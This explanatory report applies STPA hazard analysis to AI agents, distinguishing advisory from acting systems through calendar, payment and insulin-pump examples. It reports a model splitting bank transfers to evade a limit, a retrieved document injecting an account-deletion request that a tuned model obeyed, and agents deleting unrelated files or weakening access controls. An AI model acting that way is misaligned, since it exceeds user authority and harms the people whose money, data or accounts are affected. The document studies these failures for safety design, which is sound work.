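# From advice to action: hazards and responsibility when AI systems act for themselves

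## How safety engineers define losses, hazards and the system boundary

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. When a chatbot answers a question, nothing further happens until somebody reads the answer and acts on it. Developers now also connect these models to other software, so that their output can send an email, run a program, pay a bill or move a robot without a person first deciding whether that should happen. People usually call such a system an agent. Agents raise questions for safety engineers, who try to work out beforehand how a system could do harm and design it to prevent that harm. They also raise legal and ethical questions about who is responsible for any harm that occurs.

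Most of the terms safety engineers use to describe losses and hazards are older than language models. This report takes its terms from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in their *STPA Handbook*. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers use the method widely in aviation, defence and car-making, but less in the process industries.

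Older methods of hazard analysis mostly cover parts that break, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. One of the handbook's examples comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Because a ferry moves cars with their engines off, the device disabled the rental cars on board even though no part of any car had failed. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to drag them ashore.

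### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The handbook's examples include death, injury, leaked information, a failed scientific mission and dissatisfied customers. An analyst finds the losses by listing these people, asking what each of them values, and defining the loss of each thing they value as a loss to prevent. The description of a loss should not name a part or a cause, so an injury that follows from brake failure counts as a loss, but the brake failure itself does not.

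A hazard precedes a loss. It is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. Whether an accident at the plant kills anyone may depend on whether radioactive material gets out, whether a town is nearby and which way the wind blows. The plant's engineers can control whether the plant releases the material, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the town is. So the release is the hazard, the deaths are the loss, and the wind and the town belong to the environment. If the wind carries the material away from the town, the hazard has still occurred, even though nobody there dies.

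Leveson (2012) explains in *Engineering a Safer World* that a hazard results in a loss when combined with certain environmental conditions. When those conditions are absent and nobody is harmed, engineers commonly call the event an incident.

The handbook gives three criteria for a hazard:

- It is a state or condition of the system as a whole. Bad weather does not qualify, because it lies outside the system. A hydraulic leak does not qualify either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from the leak may overlook other ways of reaching the same dangerous state.
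- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It need not do so every time.
- It is something to prevent. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is what aircraft are for. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation is a hazard, because no one ever needs them to be there.

Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. The list of hazards is supposed to define what "unsafe" means for the system, so a designer can't tell from an entry such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" which conditions to prevent.

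Once engineers have listed the hazards, they can derive the safety constraints almost mechanically. A safety constraint is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard, and engineers usually write one by negating the hazard. If the hazard is that the plant releases radioactive material, the constraint is that the plant must not release it. Other constraints cover what must happen if prevention fails. If two aircraft come too close, for example, something must detect this and keep them from colliding. At this stage a constraint should not specify how it will be met, because choosing a particular warning device early can keep engineers from seeing a better solution.

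### Where the system ends

All of this assumes that the analyst knows what "the system" is. In STPA, a system is a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal. It is an abstraction, because people choose which components to count. In the handbook's example, an airline's version of an airport contains check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper's contains shops and customers. The system boundary is the line around the chosen components. The environment is whatever lies outside that boundary and affects whether a hazard becomes a loss.

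Analysts choose where to draw the system boundary, since nothing in the physical world fixes it. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts over which the system's designers have some control. The point of listing hazards is to eliminate them or limit their effects, and designers cannot do either for things they cannot influence. This advice does not settle, for instance, whether a system's users belong inside the boundary, because designers can only partly influence what users do.

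*Engineering a Safer World* uses a chemical plant to illustrate the choice of system boundary. The plant's designers would normally draw the boundary around the plant and name the uncontrolled release of chemicals as the hazard. Over the years, people may move closer because they work there or because land near a smelly plant is cheap. The designers usually cannot prevent this, but a local government can through zoning laws, and it can also plan evacuations and medical care. An analyst who draws the boundary around both the plant and the town will therefore find more hazards and more ways to deal with them.

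A narrow system boundary limits the ways engineers can control a hazard. Leveson gives the example of a hazard in launching a spacecraft, which engineers might control through the craft, the launch site, the launch procedures or some mixture of these. A team that looks only at the craft may have to accept design compromises that a small change elsewhere would have made unnecessary.

The boundary also affects who is responsible for what. Leveson holds that, once the boundaries are drawn, designers can be responsible only for the factors they can control, including any that the designers of a larger system have passed down to them as requirements. Boundaries are harder to see in software. In the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts the method for software projects, the boundary need not match any physical or technical separation and may mark only a division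 of responsibility.

### Controllers, commands and feedback

Many safety constraints need something to enforce them while the system runs. STPA represents this as a control loop, in which a controller issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has its own representation of the process's state, which engineers call the process model.

A household thermostat has all of these parts. Its goal is to keep a room within a temperature range. A sensor measures the air temperature and sends the reading to the thermostat as feedback. The thermostat updates its stored value for the room's temperature, which is a very simple process model, and compares that value with the goal. If the room is too cold, the thermostat sends a command to switch on the heating. The room warms up, the sensor takes another reading, and the loop repeats.

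The thermostat responds only to its stored temperature value. If somebody puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, that value will be too high and the heating will stay off while the room gets colder. The process model is wrong, even though no part of the system has broken.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a far more expensive case of the same problem, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component performed as its designers intended. As the lander descended, its legs unfolded and vibrated, within the limits the engineers had specified. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up, and it hit the surface at roughly 80 kilometres per hour.

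Thomas lists four ways a controller can cause a hazard. It may fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that is dangerous in the circumstances, give a suitable command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. An analyst asks, for each command in the system, when any of these could produce a hazard.

Controllers can be people as well as machines. A pilot's process model is the pilot's understanding of what the aircraft is doing. Control loops can also be stacked, as when the crew commands the autopilot and the autopilot commands the control surfaces. A diagram of these loops shows who or what can send commands to whom. Those commands may not be obeyed, so analysts also examine what happens when a command isn't carried out as intended.

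Before a system goes into use, its makers may have to persuade a regulator or a customer that the constraints will hold. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Leveson (2012) argues that engineers writing safety cases often assume the system is safe and gather evidence for that, when they should look for evidence that it is not.

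### Hazard as a source of harm

In aviation, "hazard" often refers to something like a mountain in an aircraft's path. In STPA, the mountain is part of the environment, and the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to it.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, defines a hazard more broadly, as a "potential source of harm". It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Two international standards bodies wrote the guide for the committees that draft safety standards. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical terms, has the same wording, and its examples include electric shock, crushing and drowning hazards.

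Under this definition, the hazard at the nuclear plant is the radioactive fuel itself, which is a potential source of harm from the day it arrives, whether or not any of it escapes. ISO/IEC accept this consequence and state that all products and systems include hazards. The designer's task is then to reduce the risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, to a level that society tolerates. In STPA, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, and the task is to keep the plant from ever getting into that state.

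Leveson objects to broader definitions of "hazard" because almost every state of a system has the potential to do harm. An aeroplane in flight has that potential, but the designer of an air traffic control system cannot keep every aeroplane on the ground. Limiting the term to states the system should never be in gives designers a list of hazards they can act on.

The objection is fair against the bare definition, but Guide 51 has other terms that serve some of the same purpose. A "hazardous situation" is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a "hazardous event" is one that can cause harm, such as the release of radioactive material. Both schemes can therefore describe the same accident. In practice, the difference is whether an engineer asked for a list of hazards writes down things that are dangerous by nature or conditions that the design must rule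 out.

Harm is also a narrower idea than loss, especially in the road vehicle standard that *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, compares with STPA. That standard limits harm to physical injury to people, which would exclude a leaked medical record. In STPA, such a leak is a loss if a stakeholder finds it unacceptable, so the method is easier to apply to software that mostly handles information.

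### A language model with tools

Software does not usually cause a loss by itself. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework glossary points out that software has to run in some context, and that the context helps determine which losses are possible. For a language model, much of that context is its tools, which are the programs, accounts and devices it can operate by issuing a command.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes how a model uses tools through other software. A developer specifies which operations are available and what information each one needs. When given a task, the model can respond with a structured request that names one of these operations and fills in the details. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, the result is a temperature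 reading for Paris, which the model uses to write a sentence about the weather there. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that the software may belong to the company that built the application or may run on the model developer's servers.

A weather report takes one round, but an agent may go through many, with each result feeding into the next request. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the scenario, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change, revealing the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

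Doshi and colleagues analyse the agent with an adapted form of STPA. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so hearing late about a change is also a loss. The first loss leads to a requirement that emails about an event contain only its essential details, unless the user has authorised more.

The control loop fits this agent fairly well. The model is the controller, and the calendar and the email account are the process. The controller's process model is roughly the text available to it: the task, its own earlier requests and whatever the tools have returned. When the model requests a change to the meeting, the software makes the change in the calendar and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request.

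## What separates advising from acting

The calendar agent moved a meeting and sent the user's colleagues an email disclosing the user's treatment, without anyone seeing the change or the email first. A chatbot could have recommended the same change and drafted the same email, but the treatment would have stayed private unless the user sent it. A system is an acting system, or agent, if it changes anything outside itself before a person decides; otherwise, it is advisory.

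The decision has to be about the output itself. The calendar agent's user had decided to hand over the task, but nobody had decided to send that email. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, covers a more destructive version of this. An agent may complete a harmless task but also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls, which the user never chose and may not notice because the task succeeded.

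What counts as "outside" depends on the system boundary. For this test, a convenient boundary encloses the model and the software that relays its requests, leaving the calendar, bank account or robot arm outside. An analyst listing hazards may well draw a wider boundary.

One product can advise on some things and act on others, so the test applies to each kind of command separately. Claude Code, a coding agent, waits for the user's approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. While it waits for approval it is only advising, because nothing changes until the user decides, even though software then carries out the command. If the user lets it run without approvals, the same model with the same tools is acting. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with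 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls much the same property "directness of impact", meaning how far a system affects the world without a person intervening. The paper treats it as a matter of degree and as one of four traits that make a system more of an agent. The others are reaching a goal without detailed instructions, behaving as if in pursuit of a measurable objective, and planning over a long period. A yes-or-no test is easier to apply to a list of commands, but some of the hard cases below are matters of degree.

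### Capability, autonomy and physical form

A system's capability, meaning how well it performs its tasks, does not determine whether it advises or acts, since a very capable model can be purely advisory and even a crude script can act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that scores well on benchmarks but must consult its user before every action.

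Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the models the same and changed only whether they could act. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to get around it. When asked to transfer $2,000, a model that could only reply in text refused and cited the limit. Given a transfer tool, the same model made two transfers of $1,000. When requests described the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama 3.1 made or attempted a forbidden transfer 85% of the time with the tool, but its text-only replies never broke the rules.

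The size of the jump is weak evidence about current systems, because the two models in the experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat a model's answer about a rule as evidence that its commands will follow the rule.

Autonomy is how long, or how far, a system works without human involvement. Anthropic measured it in Claude Code by timing how long the agent worked before it stopped. The median stretch of work was about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic contrasts this with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

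Neither number measures whether anything outside the system changed. An agent has only given advice if it reads for 45 minutes and returns a report, but it has acted if it pays a bill, even if that takes two seconds. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from access to tools, giving the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but may run all day in the background with nobody watching.

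Chan and colleagues regard many factory robots as autonomous but not as agents, because the robots affect only the product they are making. Under the test used here, those robots do act, because they change the product without anyone deciding on each movement. The test requires less than most ideas of agency do, since a system can pass it without having goals or plans.

A system does not need a body to act either, since a program can empty a bank account. Being part of a machine is also not enough, as a parking sensor is built into a car but only beeps. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research on agent safety, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) group robots with agents that run code, click buttons and submit forms. In all of these, a decision inside the system becomes a real action. They add that failures in robots are often more damaging and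 harder to reverse.

Saving a draft file and wiping a database both count as acting, so the test does not measure how much is at stake. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents, and 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

### Four stages of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added the idea that automation can enter at four different stages of a task:

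- acquiring information, as when radar tracks the aircraft in a region;
- analysing it, as when software projects their paths and finds that two will come too close;
- selecting a decision, as when the software recommends that one of them turn;
- carrying the decision out, as when the software sends the turn to the aircraft's autopilot.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A chatbot that searches the web, compares what it finds and recommends a course of action automates most of the first three stages and none of the fourth. A system usually moves from advising to acting when it carries out a decision as well as selecting it.

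An AI system can begin acting while it is still gathering information, because doing so sometimes has effects of its own. An agent that looks up a patient's symptoms on an outside website has disclosed them to whoever runs the site.

The ten-level scale shows how small the step from advising to acting can be. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. An attentive operator might make the same choices at either level, but if the operator has left the room, only the level-six system acts.

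### Two scales for AI agents

Recent scales for AI agents measure different things. Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role of the user. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines its levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The levels in each row of this table therefore share a number but are not equivalent.

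| Level | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the model controls (Mitchell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and approves any action the agent proposes | Only the text that the program displays |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Which of several paths the program takes |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
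| 4 | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent or switch it off | New code, which the system writes and runs |

On the scale of Feng and colleagues, an agent begins to act without a further decision from the user at level 2, where it first works on its own tasks while the user does something else. At level 4 the agent again needs approval, but only for certain actions. A level 4 agent that must ask before making payments therefore only advises on payments, but acts on its own in everything else.

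An agent can have a high level of autonomy and still do little to the world. Feng and colleagues follow one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, through all five levels. Even at level 5, where the agent plans, downloads data and runs its own analysis without help, it only produces a document and changes some files on the user's computer. A person still decides what to do about the economy.

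Whether an AI system advises or acts depends on what its functions do. Mitchell and colleagues' scale appears to put the change from advising to acting at level 3, where the model's output first makes a function run. But a level 2 system that chooses between "send a refund" and "do nothing" also moves money without a person deciding, and a level 3 system that can only look up the weather changes almost nothing. Mitchell and colleagues place their own boundary much higher on the scale, arguing that developers should not build systems that write and run their own code beyond preset limits.

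*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, shows that the scales also use the same words in different ways. In the scale that Morris and others proposed in 2023, the "consultant" is the AI, which helps when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user.

### The point of execution

Several papers from 2026 locate the change from advising to acting at the moment of execution, not in the design of the whole agent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an execution boundary as the last point at which a proposed action can be refused before it has an outside effect. The model's output is only data until it crosses that boundary and reaches a mechanism that holds passwords, moves money or controls a device.

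An agent turns a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, and the plan into a specific command with an amount and a recipient. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, point out that this command may differ from what the user asked for. A person may also have approved an earlier version, or the facts that justified the approval may have changed. They therefore propose checking the final command against the rules and current evidence, then issuing a single-use permit for it. In each of 100 trials with simulated transfers, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permit produced exactly one transfer. This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but they acknowledge that it offers no protection if an agent can reach the money by another route.

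Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, explain the change from advising to acting in terms of authority. They hold that content such as defamation is harmful because of what the text contains, but whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised. In their notation, an action *a* stays within bounds only if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, where auth(*a*) is the authority the action uses and *A* is the authority the user granted. A command to delete user 7731 is harmless as text, but whether running it is harmful depends on whether anyone authorised the deletion, which cannot be determined from the command alone.

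Li and Zhao conclude that training a model cannot make its actions safe, because the model does not see what the user has authorised. One of their own examples suggests this is too strong. An agent retrieves a document containing a request to demonstrate an account-deletion feature on a real user. A model specially trained to resist such attacks carried out deletions in 78% of cases of this kind, whereas the original model refused. The original model had only text to go on, so text can provide some evidence of what the user has authorised. The example does support their practical proposal to have separate software check each command against a record of what the user allowed.

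Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, asks whether a decision should become executable at all. Many systems add up the evidence for an action and go ahead when the total passes a threshold:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … ≥ *θ*

Each *x* is a piece of evidence, each *w* is its weight, and *θ* is the threshold. Lavi points out that enough favourable evidence can push the total over the threshold even when an essential condition fails. In his example, a platform is about to suspend an account because of repeated automated flags and a high confidence score, but nobody has checked whether someone else had taken over the user's device. Lavi would require that check however high the score. The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definitions. Engineers still have the harder job of deciding which conditions are essential.

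In all three proposals, software can do the checking. A command that passes such a check without a person's involvement still counts as an action under the test, however careful the check. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the model was still acting when the simulated bank's safety constraint blocked a forbidden transfer.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model writes a program this afternoon and a scheduler runs it tonight. If a person read the program and scheduled it, the model gave advice. If the model scheduled the program itself, or saved it in a folder whose contents run every night, the model acted, because no person decided to run it. This is true even if somebody could have looked at the program during the evening. The delay also means that an approval can go out of date. A program that deletes inactive accounts may be correct at three in the afternoon and wrong by midnight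 if a customer has logged in since. Wu and colleagues propose a check at the moment of execution, which would address this.

Anthropic counts sending a message to another agent as an action, and Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI. Neither position requires a person between the two agents. Applying the test means following the request along the chain until it reaches either a person or an outside effect. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot consults a medical agent and passes the answer to the person who asked, so the pair only advises. If the medical agent instead orders a prescription, the pair has acted, even though the chatbot only sent a message. Li and Zhao list as an open problem how much of the user's authority should pass to the second agent.

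An agent that publishes a post nobody has reviewed has acted, because it has changed something outside the system. Wu and colleagues likewise include disclosing information among the actions that need control. A post that reveals someone's address does harm as soon as it is published, while one that gives bad investment advice loses readers money only if they follow it. A false claim reaches one person in a private chat but may reach millions on a public page. For posts, it therefore seems wrong to class disinformation as content that is equally harmful whatever system surrounds it, as Li and Zhao would.

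**Suggested code that a person runs.** A programmer asks a chatbot for code, pastes it into a terminal and runs it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agents, treats harm from such code as harm through a user acting on a chatbot's output, and contrasts it with an agent that breaks into a website directly. The chatbot is advising, because nothing happens until the programmer runs the code. This is true even if the programmer can't read the code, but such a programmer has decided to run it without deciding on most of what it does. How much the person decides can therefore vary among cases that all count as advising.

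When a person sends an AI system's drafts unread, the system is still advisory because a person takes the last step. Yet an office worker who sends two hundred drafts without opening them adds very little to a system that sends them automatically. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about level 4 agents, whose users may approve actions out of habit. The test can establish that there is a human intermediary, but establishing whether that person is paying attention requires evidence about how people review outputs.

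Testing whether a system changes anything can miss a failure to act. If software is supposed to close a valve when the pressure rises and does not, the tank may burst even though the software issued no command. In STPA, failing to give a necessary command is one of the four ways a controller can cause a hazard. It makes sense to classify a system by its job, so software meant to close the valve is an acting system even when it fails to do so. An alarm meant to alert an operator is still advisory if it stays silent, although the operator may then have no chance to decide.

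Lavi treats not acting as a proper outcome, in which the system waits, asks for information or passes the matter to a person. That is reasonable for suspending an account, where waiting usually does little harm, but for the valve, waiting could be more dangerous than acting.

A distressed person may suffer simply from reading something cruel that a chatbot tells them. Read literally, the test counts this as acting, since someone outside the system has changed before deciding anything. Li and Zhao would call it harmful content, because the harm comes from the text and not from any use of authority. Both descriptions are partly right. A reader who follows instructions to mix two cleaning products has made a choice, however badly informed, while a cruel message can hurt its reader before any choice is made. Between these cases are conversations that wear down a person's judgement over weeks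 and then influence a decision, and no clear line divides these from ordinary advice. A chatbot with no tools can cause all of these harms, so removing a system's tools does not prevent them.

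## How a hazard statement changes when the software acts

Giving a model tools lets it cause losses that its text alone could not. A list of hazards for the advisory system may therefore be too short for the acting one. The argument for this has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and that the system's designers can prevent.
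2. With an advisory system, the state just before the loss comes about only after a user's decision.
3. The user is outside the system boundary, because designers do not control what users decide.
4. Therefore, the only hazard of an advisory system is bad output, such as a wrong recommendation.
5. With an acting system, the system's own commands bring about the state just before the loss.
6. Therefore, for an acting system, that state is itself a hazard.

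The argument is right about systems that act but weaker on systems that advise, because engineers often count users as part of the system and some advice does harm before the user decides anything.

### A program that pays suppliers

Suppose a company receives invoices from its suppliers, each with a bank account to pay. Sometimes the account is wrong, because somebody mistyped a digit or because a thief sent a convincing letter announcing that the supplier had changed banks. The company is considering three versions of a program to help:

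- The suggesting version reads each invoice and displays the supplier, the amount and the account. A clerk types the payment into the bank's website.
- The preparing version fills in the payment on the bank's website and saves it as a draft. The clerk checks the draft and approves it.
- The paying version sends the payment itself.

The losses are the same in all three versions: the company loses money, or a supplier goes unpaid. The table gives the rest of the analysis. Under the argument's system boundary, the program and whatever its commands control are inside the system, and the clerk is outside. An "unverified" account is one that nobody has confirmed with the supplier.

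| | Suggesting | Preparing | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The screen shows an unverified account as the supplier's | A draft payment to an unverified account is ready for approval | Money leaves the company for an unverified account; a valid invoice is still unpaid after its due date |
| Safety constraints | The screen must not show an unverified account as the supplier's | The bank's website must not hold a draft payment to an unverified account | Money must not leave the company for an unverified account; the company must pay each valid invoice by its due date |
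| Unsafe commands | Displaying an account that nobody has verified | Creating a draft when nobody has verified the account; leaving a draft in place after the supplier reports a fraud | Paying when nobody has verified the account; paying before a check on new bank details has finished; not paying a valid invoice |

The suggesting version has no authority over the clerk, so it issues no commands in the strict sense, and the table lists its closest equivalent. The preparing version acts on drafts but only advises on payments, because no money moves until the clerk approves. The hazard concerns the money itself only in the paying version.

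The version that pays invoices by itself also adds the hazard that a skipped invoice may stay unpaid until the supplier complains. In the first two versions, the clerk is still responsible for paying on time and may notice if the program skips an invoice.

The hazard statements refer to unverified accounts rather than wrong ones because a program can check whether somebody has verified an account but often cannot tell whether the account is wrong. An unverified account may turn out to be the supplier's, in which case the company loses nothing, but it still counts as a hazard because in the worst case it belongs to a thief.

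Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe command in five parts: the controller, the way the command is unsafe (its type), the command itself, the context and the resulting hazard. For the paying version, one entry would be that the program (controller) issues (type) a payment (command) when nobody has verified the account (context), so money goes to an unverified account (hazard). The context is essential because the program's purpose is to make payments, and engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context.

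The context must also describe the real situation, not the controller's record of it. In this method, it is a mistake to write "The program pays when it has wrongly recorded the account as verified", because the wrong record is only one possible cause of the unsafe command. An analyst looks for causes later, and for a language model there may be many. For example, the text that serves as its process model could include a forged email describing the account as verified.

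Writing out the commands can also reveal a gap in the list of hazards. An analyst might realise that the program could pay the same invoice twice. If the account is verified and the payment is on time, this leads to neither of the hazards listed for the paying version. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing. Here, the missing hazard is that the company pays more than it owes.

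Designers of an acting system can have separate software check each command before it runs, as Li and Zhao propose. For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into exact limits that such software can enforce. There are four kinds of rule, and each has a counterpart for payments:

- Some commands the software always blocks, such as a payment to an unverified account.
- Some it requires, such as a notice to the supplier after every payment.
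- Some it allows without asking anyone, such as a small payment to a verified account.
- For the rest, it asks a person to confirm, for instance when a supplier's name has changed.

Doshi and colleagues tested a model of their calendar design with a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The result applies only to a simplified model of the agent and depends on accurate labels for which information is private. A payment rule would likewise fail if somebody had marked the thief's account as verified.

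The designers of the version that only makes suggestions cannot add such a check. They can restrict which accounts the program displays, but not which account the clerk types into the bank's website.

### Counting the wrong payments

To illustrate how much the change could matter, suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a year and the program picks the wrong account for 0.2% of them. A clerk who checks the accounts would catch 90% of these errors. The company could replace the clerk with a payment hold, which would catch 80% of them by delaying each payment for a day while separate software compares the account with older records.

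- Wrong accounts chosen by the program: 10,000 × 0.002 = 20
- Wrong payments with the clerk: 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2
- Wrong payments with neither the clerk nor the hold: 20
- Wrong payments with the hold but no clerk: 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4

The program makes 20 errors in every case. A test of its accuracy would therefore give the same result for the suggesting and paying versions, even though the first leads to 2 wrong payments and the second to as many as 20. To get back to 2 wrong payments without the clerk, the company would need a program that makes a tenth as many errors, or a hold that catches 90% of them.

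Using both the clerk and the hold would reduce the expected number to 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4, but only if the two miss errors independently, which they may not. A forged letter that persuades the clerk could also have persuaded whoever updated the supplier's records. The thief's account would then match the records, and the hold would not catch the error.

The hold prevents most of the wrong payments, but the program still issues 20 unsafe commands. STPA keeps such commands on the list even when a safeguard exists. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brakes may fail to engage on landing. The pilots can brake by hand, but the analyst still lists the failure, because the pilots may not react in time and because nobody would deliberately design the automatic brakes to fail. For the same reasons, the company should keep trying to reduce the 20 errors after introducing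 the hold.

### Insulin advice and insulin delivery

People with diabetes who take insulin can be harmed by too much of it, which makes their blood glucose fall too low, or by too little, which lets it rise too high. Some use software that suggests a dose, and others use software that commands a pump to deliver one.

*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* describes the iBolus app, a dose calculator for people who inject insulin themselves. The user enters a glucose reading, and the app calculates a dose from that reading, its trend, the user's settings and the insulin still active from the last injection. The app automates only this calculation, despite the word "automated" in the title.

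The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for software that gives advice about insulin and software that controls its delivery. Its *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers software that recommends changes to a patient's insulin treatment, and its *Product Classification* places some dose calculators under the same regulation. Its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses and commands a pump to deliver them.

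The risks in the two orders differ in roughly the way the argument implies. For the advisory device, they include wrong or extreme recommendations, users misreading the results, and corrupted data that leads to a bad recommendation. For the automated controller, they include delivering the wrong amount of the drug and failing to treat the patient because the software has lost contact with the pump or glucose sensor.

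The requirements differ too. Makers of advisory devices must show that users can understand the recommendations, and must not intend the device for automated dosing. Makers of automated controllers must show that treatment stays safe when communication fails, and their software must record every command it issues and the pump's confirmation. FDA nevertheless puts both kinds of device in class II, its middle risk class, so the controller is not in a stricter class just because it acts.

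FDA has acknowledged that meeting these requirements does not remove the hazard. When it authorised the first controller in this category, it warned that the software could still calculate a dose incorrectly, issue the wrong command or delay delivery, as quoted by MobiHealthNews.

Using STPA, an analyst might write the controller's main hazard as "the pump delivers more insulin than the patient's glucose level requires". One unsafe command would be to deliver insulin when glucose is already low. Delivery can also continue over time, unlike a payment, so the analyst has to consider commands that stop too soon or last too long. A controller that FDA reviewed for the company Insulet can increase, decrease and pause delivery, and each of these could be unsafe in some context. For example, if it pauses delivery correctly but resumes too late, the patient's glucose may rise too high.

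Nobody needs to look at these commands before the pump carries them out. One Medtronic algorithm has no user interface, according to its FDA *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026). Settings and alerts appear on the pump or in a phone app.

These rules only partly support the argument. The FDA describes the advisory device's risks mostly in terms of its output, but one of those risks is that a user may misread the output. The FDA also makes the manufacturer responsible for showing that users understand the output. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that users are outside the system.

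### Whether users are outside the system

STPA often puts people inside the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas analyse the commands of an aircraft's crew in the same way as those of its automatic brakes. An analyst working for the company that pays suppliers would probably put the clerk inside the boundary too, since the company trains the clerk and decides what the clerk must check.

With this wider boundary, "money leaves the company for an unverified account" is a hazard in all three versions of the program, and it was one before the company had a program, when the clerk read paper invoices. The objection is that the only difference between advising and acting is where the analyst chose to draw the boundary.

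Engineers' treatment of real advisory systems supports this objection. Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which displays instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Engineering a Safer World* includes among the hazards of TCAS two aircraft coming too close together, an aircraft flying into the ground and a pilot losing control, so bad output is not the only hazard of an advisory system. These events can count as TCAS hazards even though the pilots normally do the flying, because the hazards are worded as events that TCAS "causes or contributes to", which covers a wrong instruction that a pilot follows.

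*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. The tool produces only analysis, but the paper counts the on-call engineer as a controller, along with the model and the software that checks the model's work. One of the hazards is that a report goes out by email with unresolved errors.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define the system more broadly still. They analyse a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally, and treat the whole company as the system, including the people who instruct the agent and review its code. One of their eight hazards is that the company's safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. An analyst who looked only at the model's output could not have found that hazard, because finding it also requires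 examining the company's safeguards.

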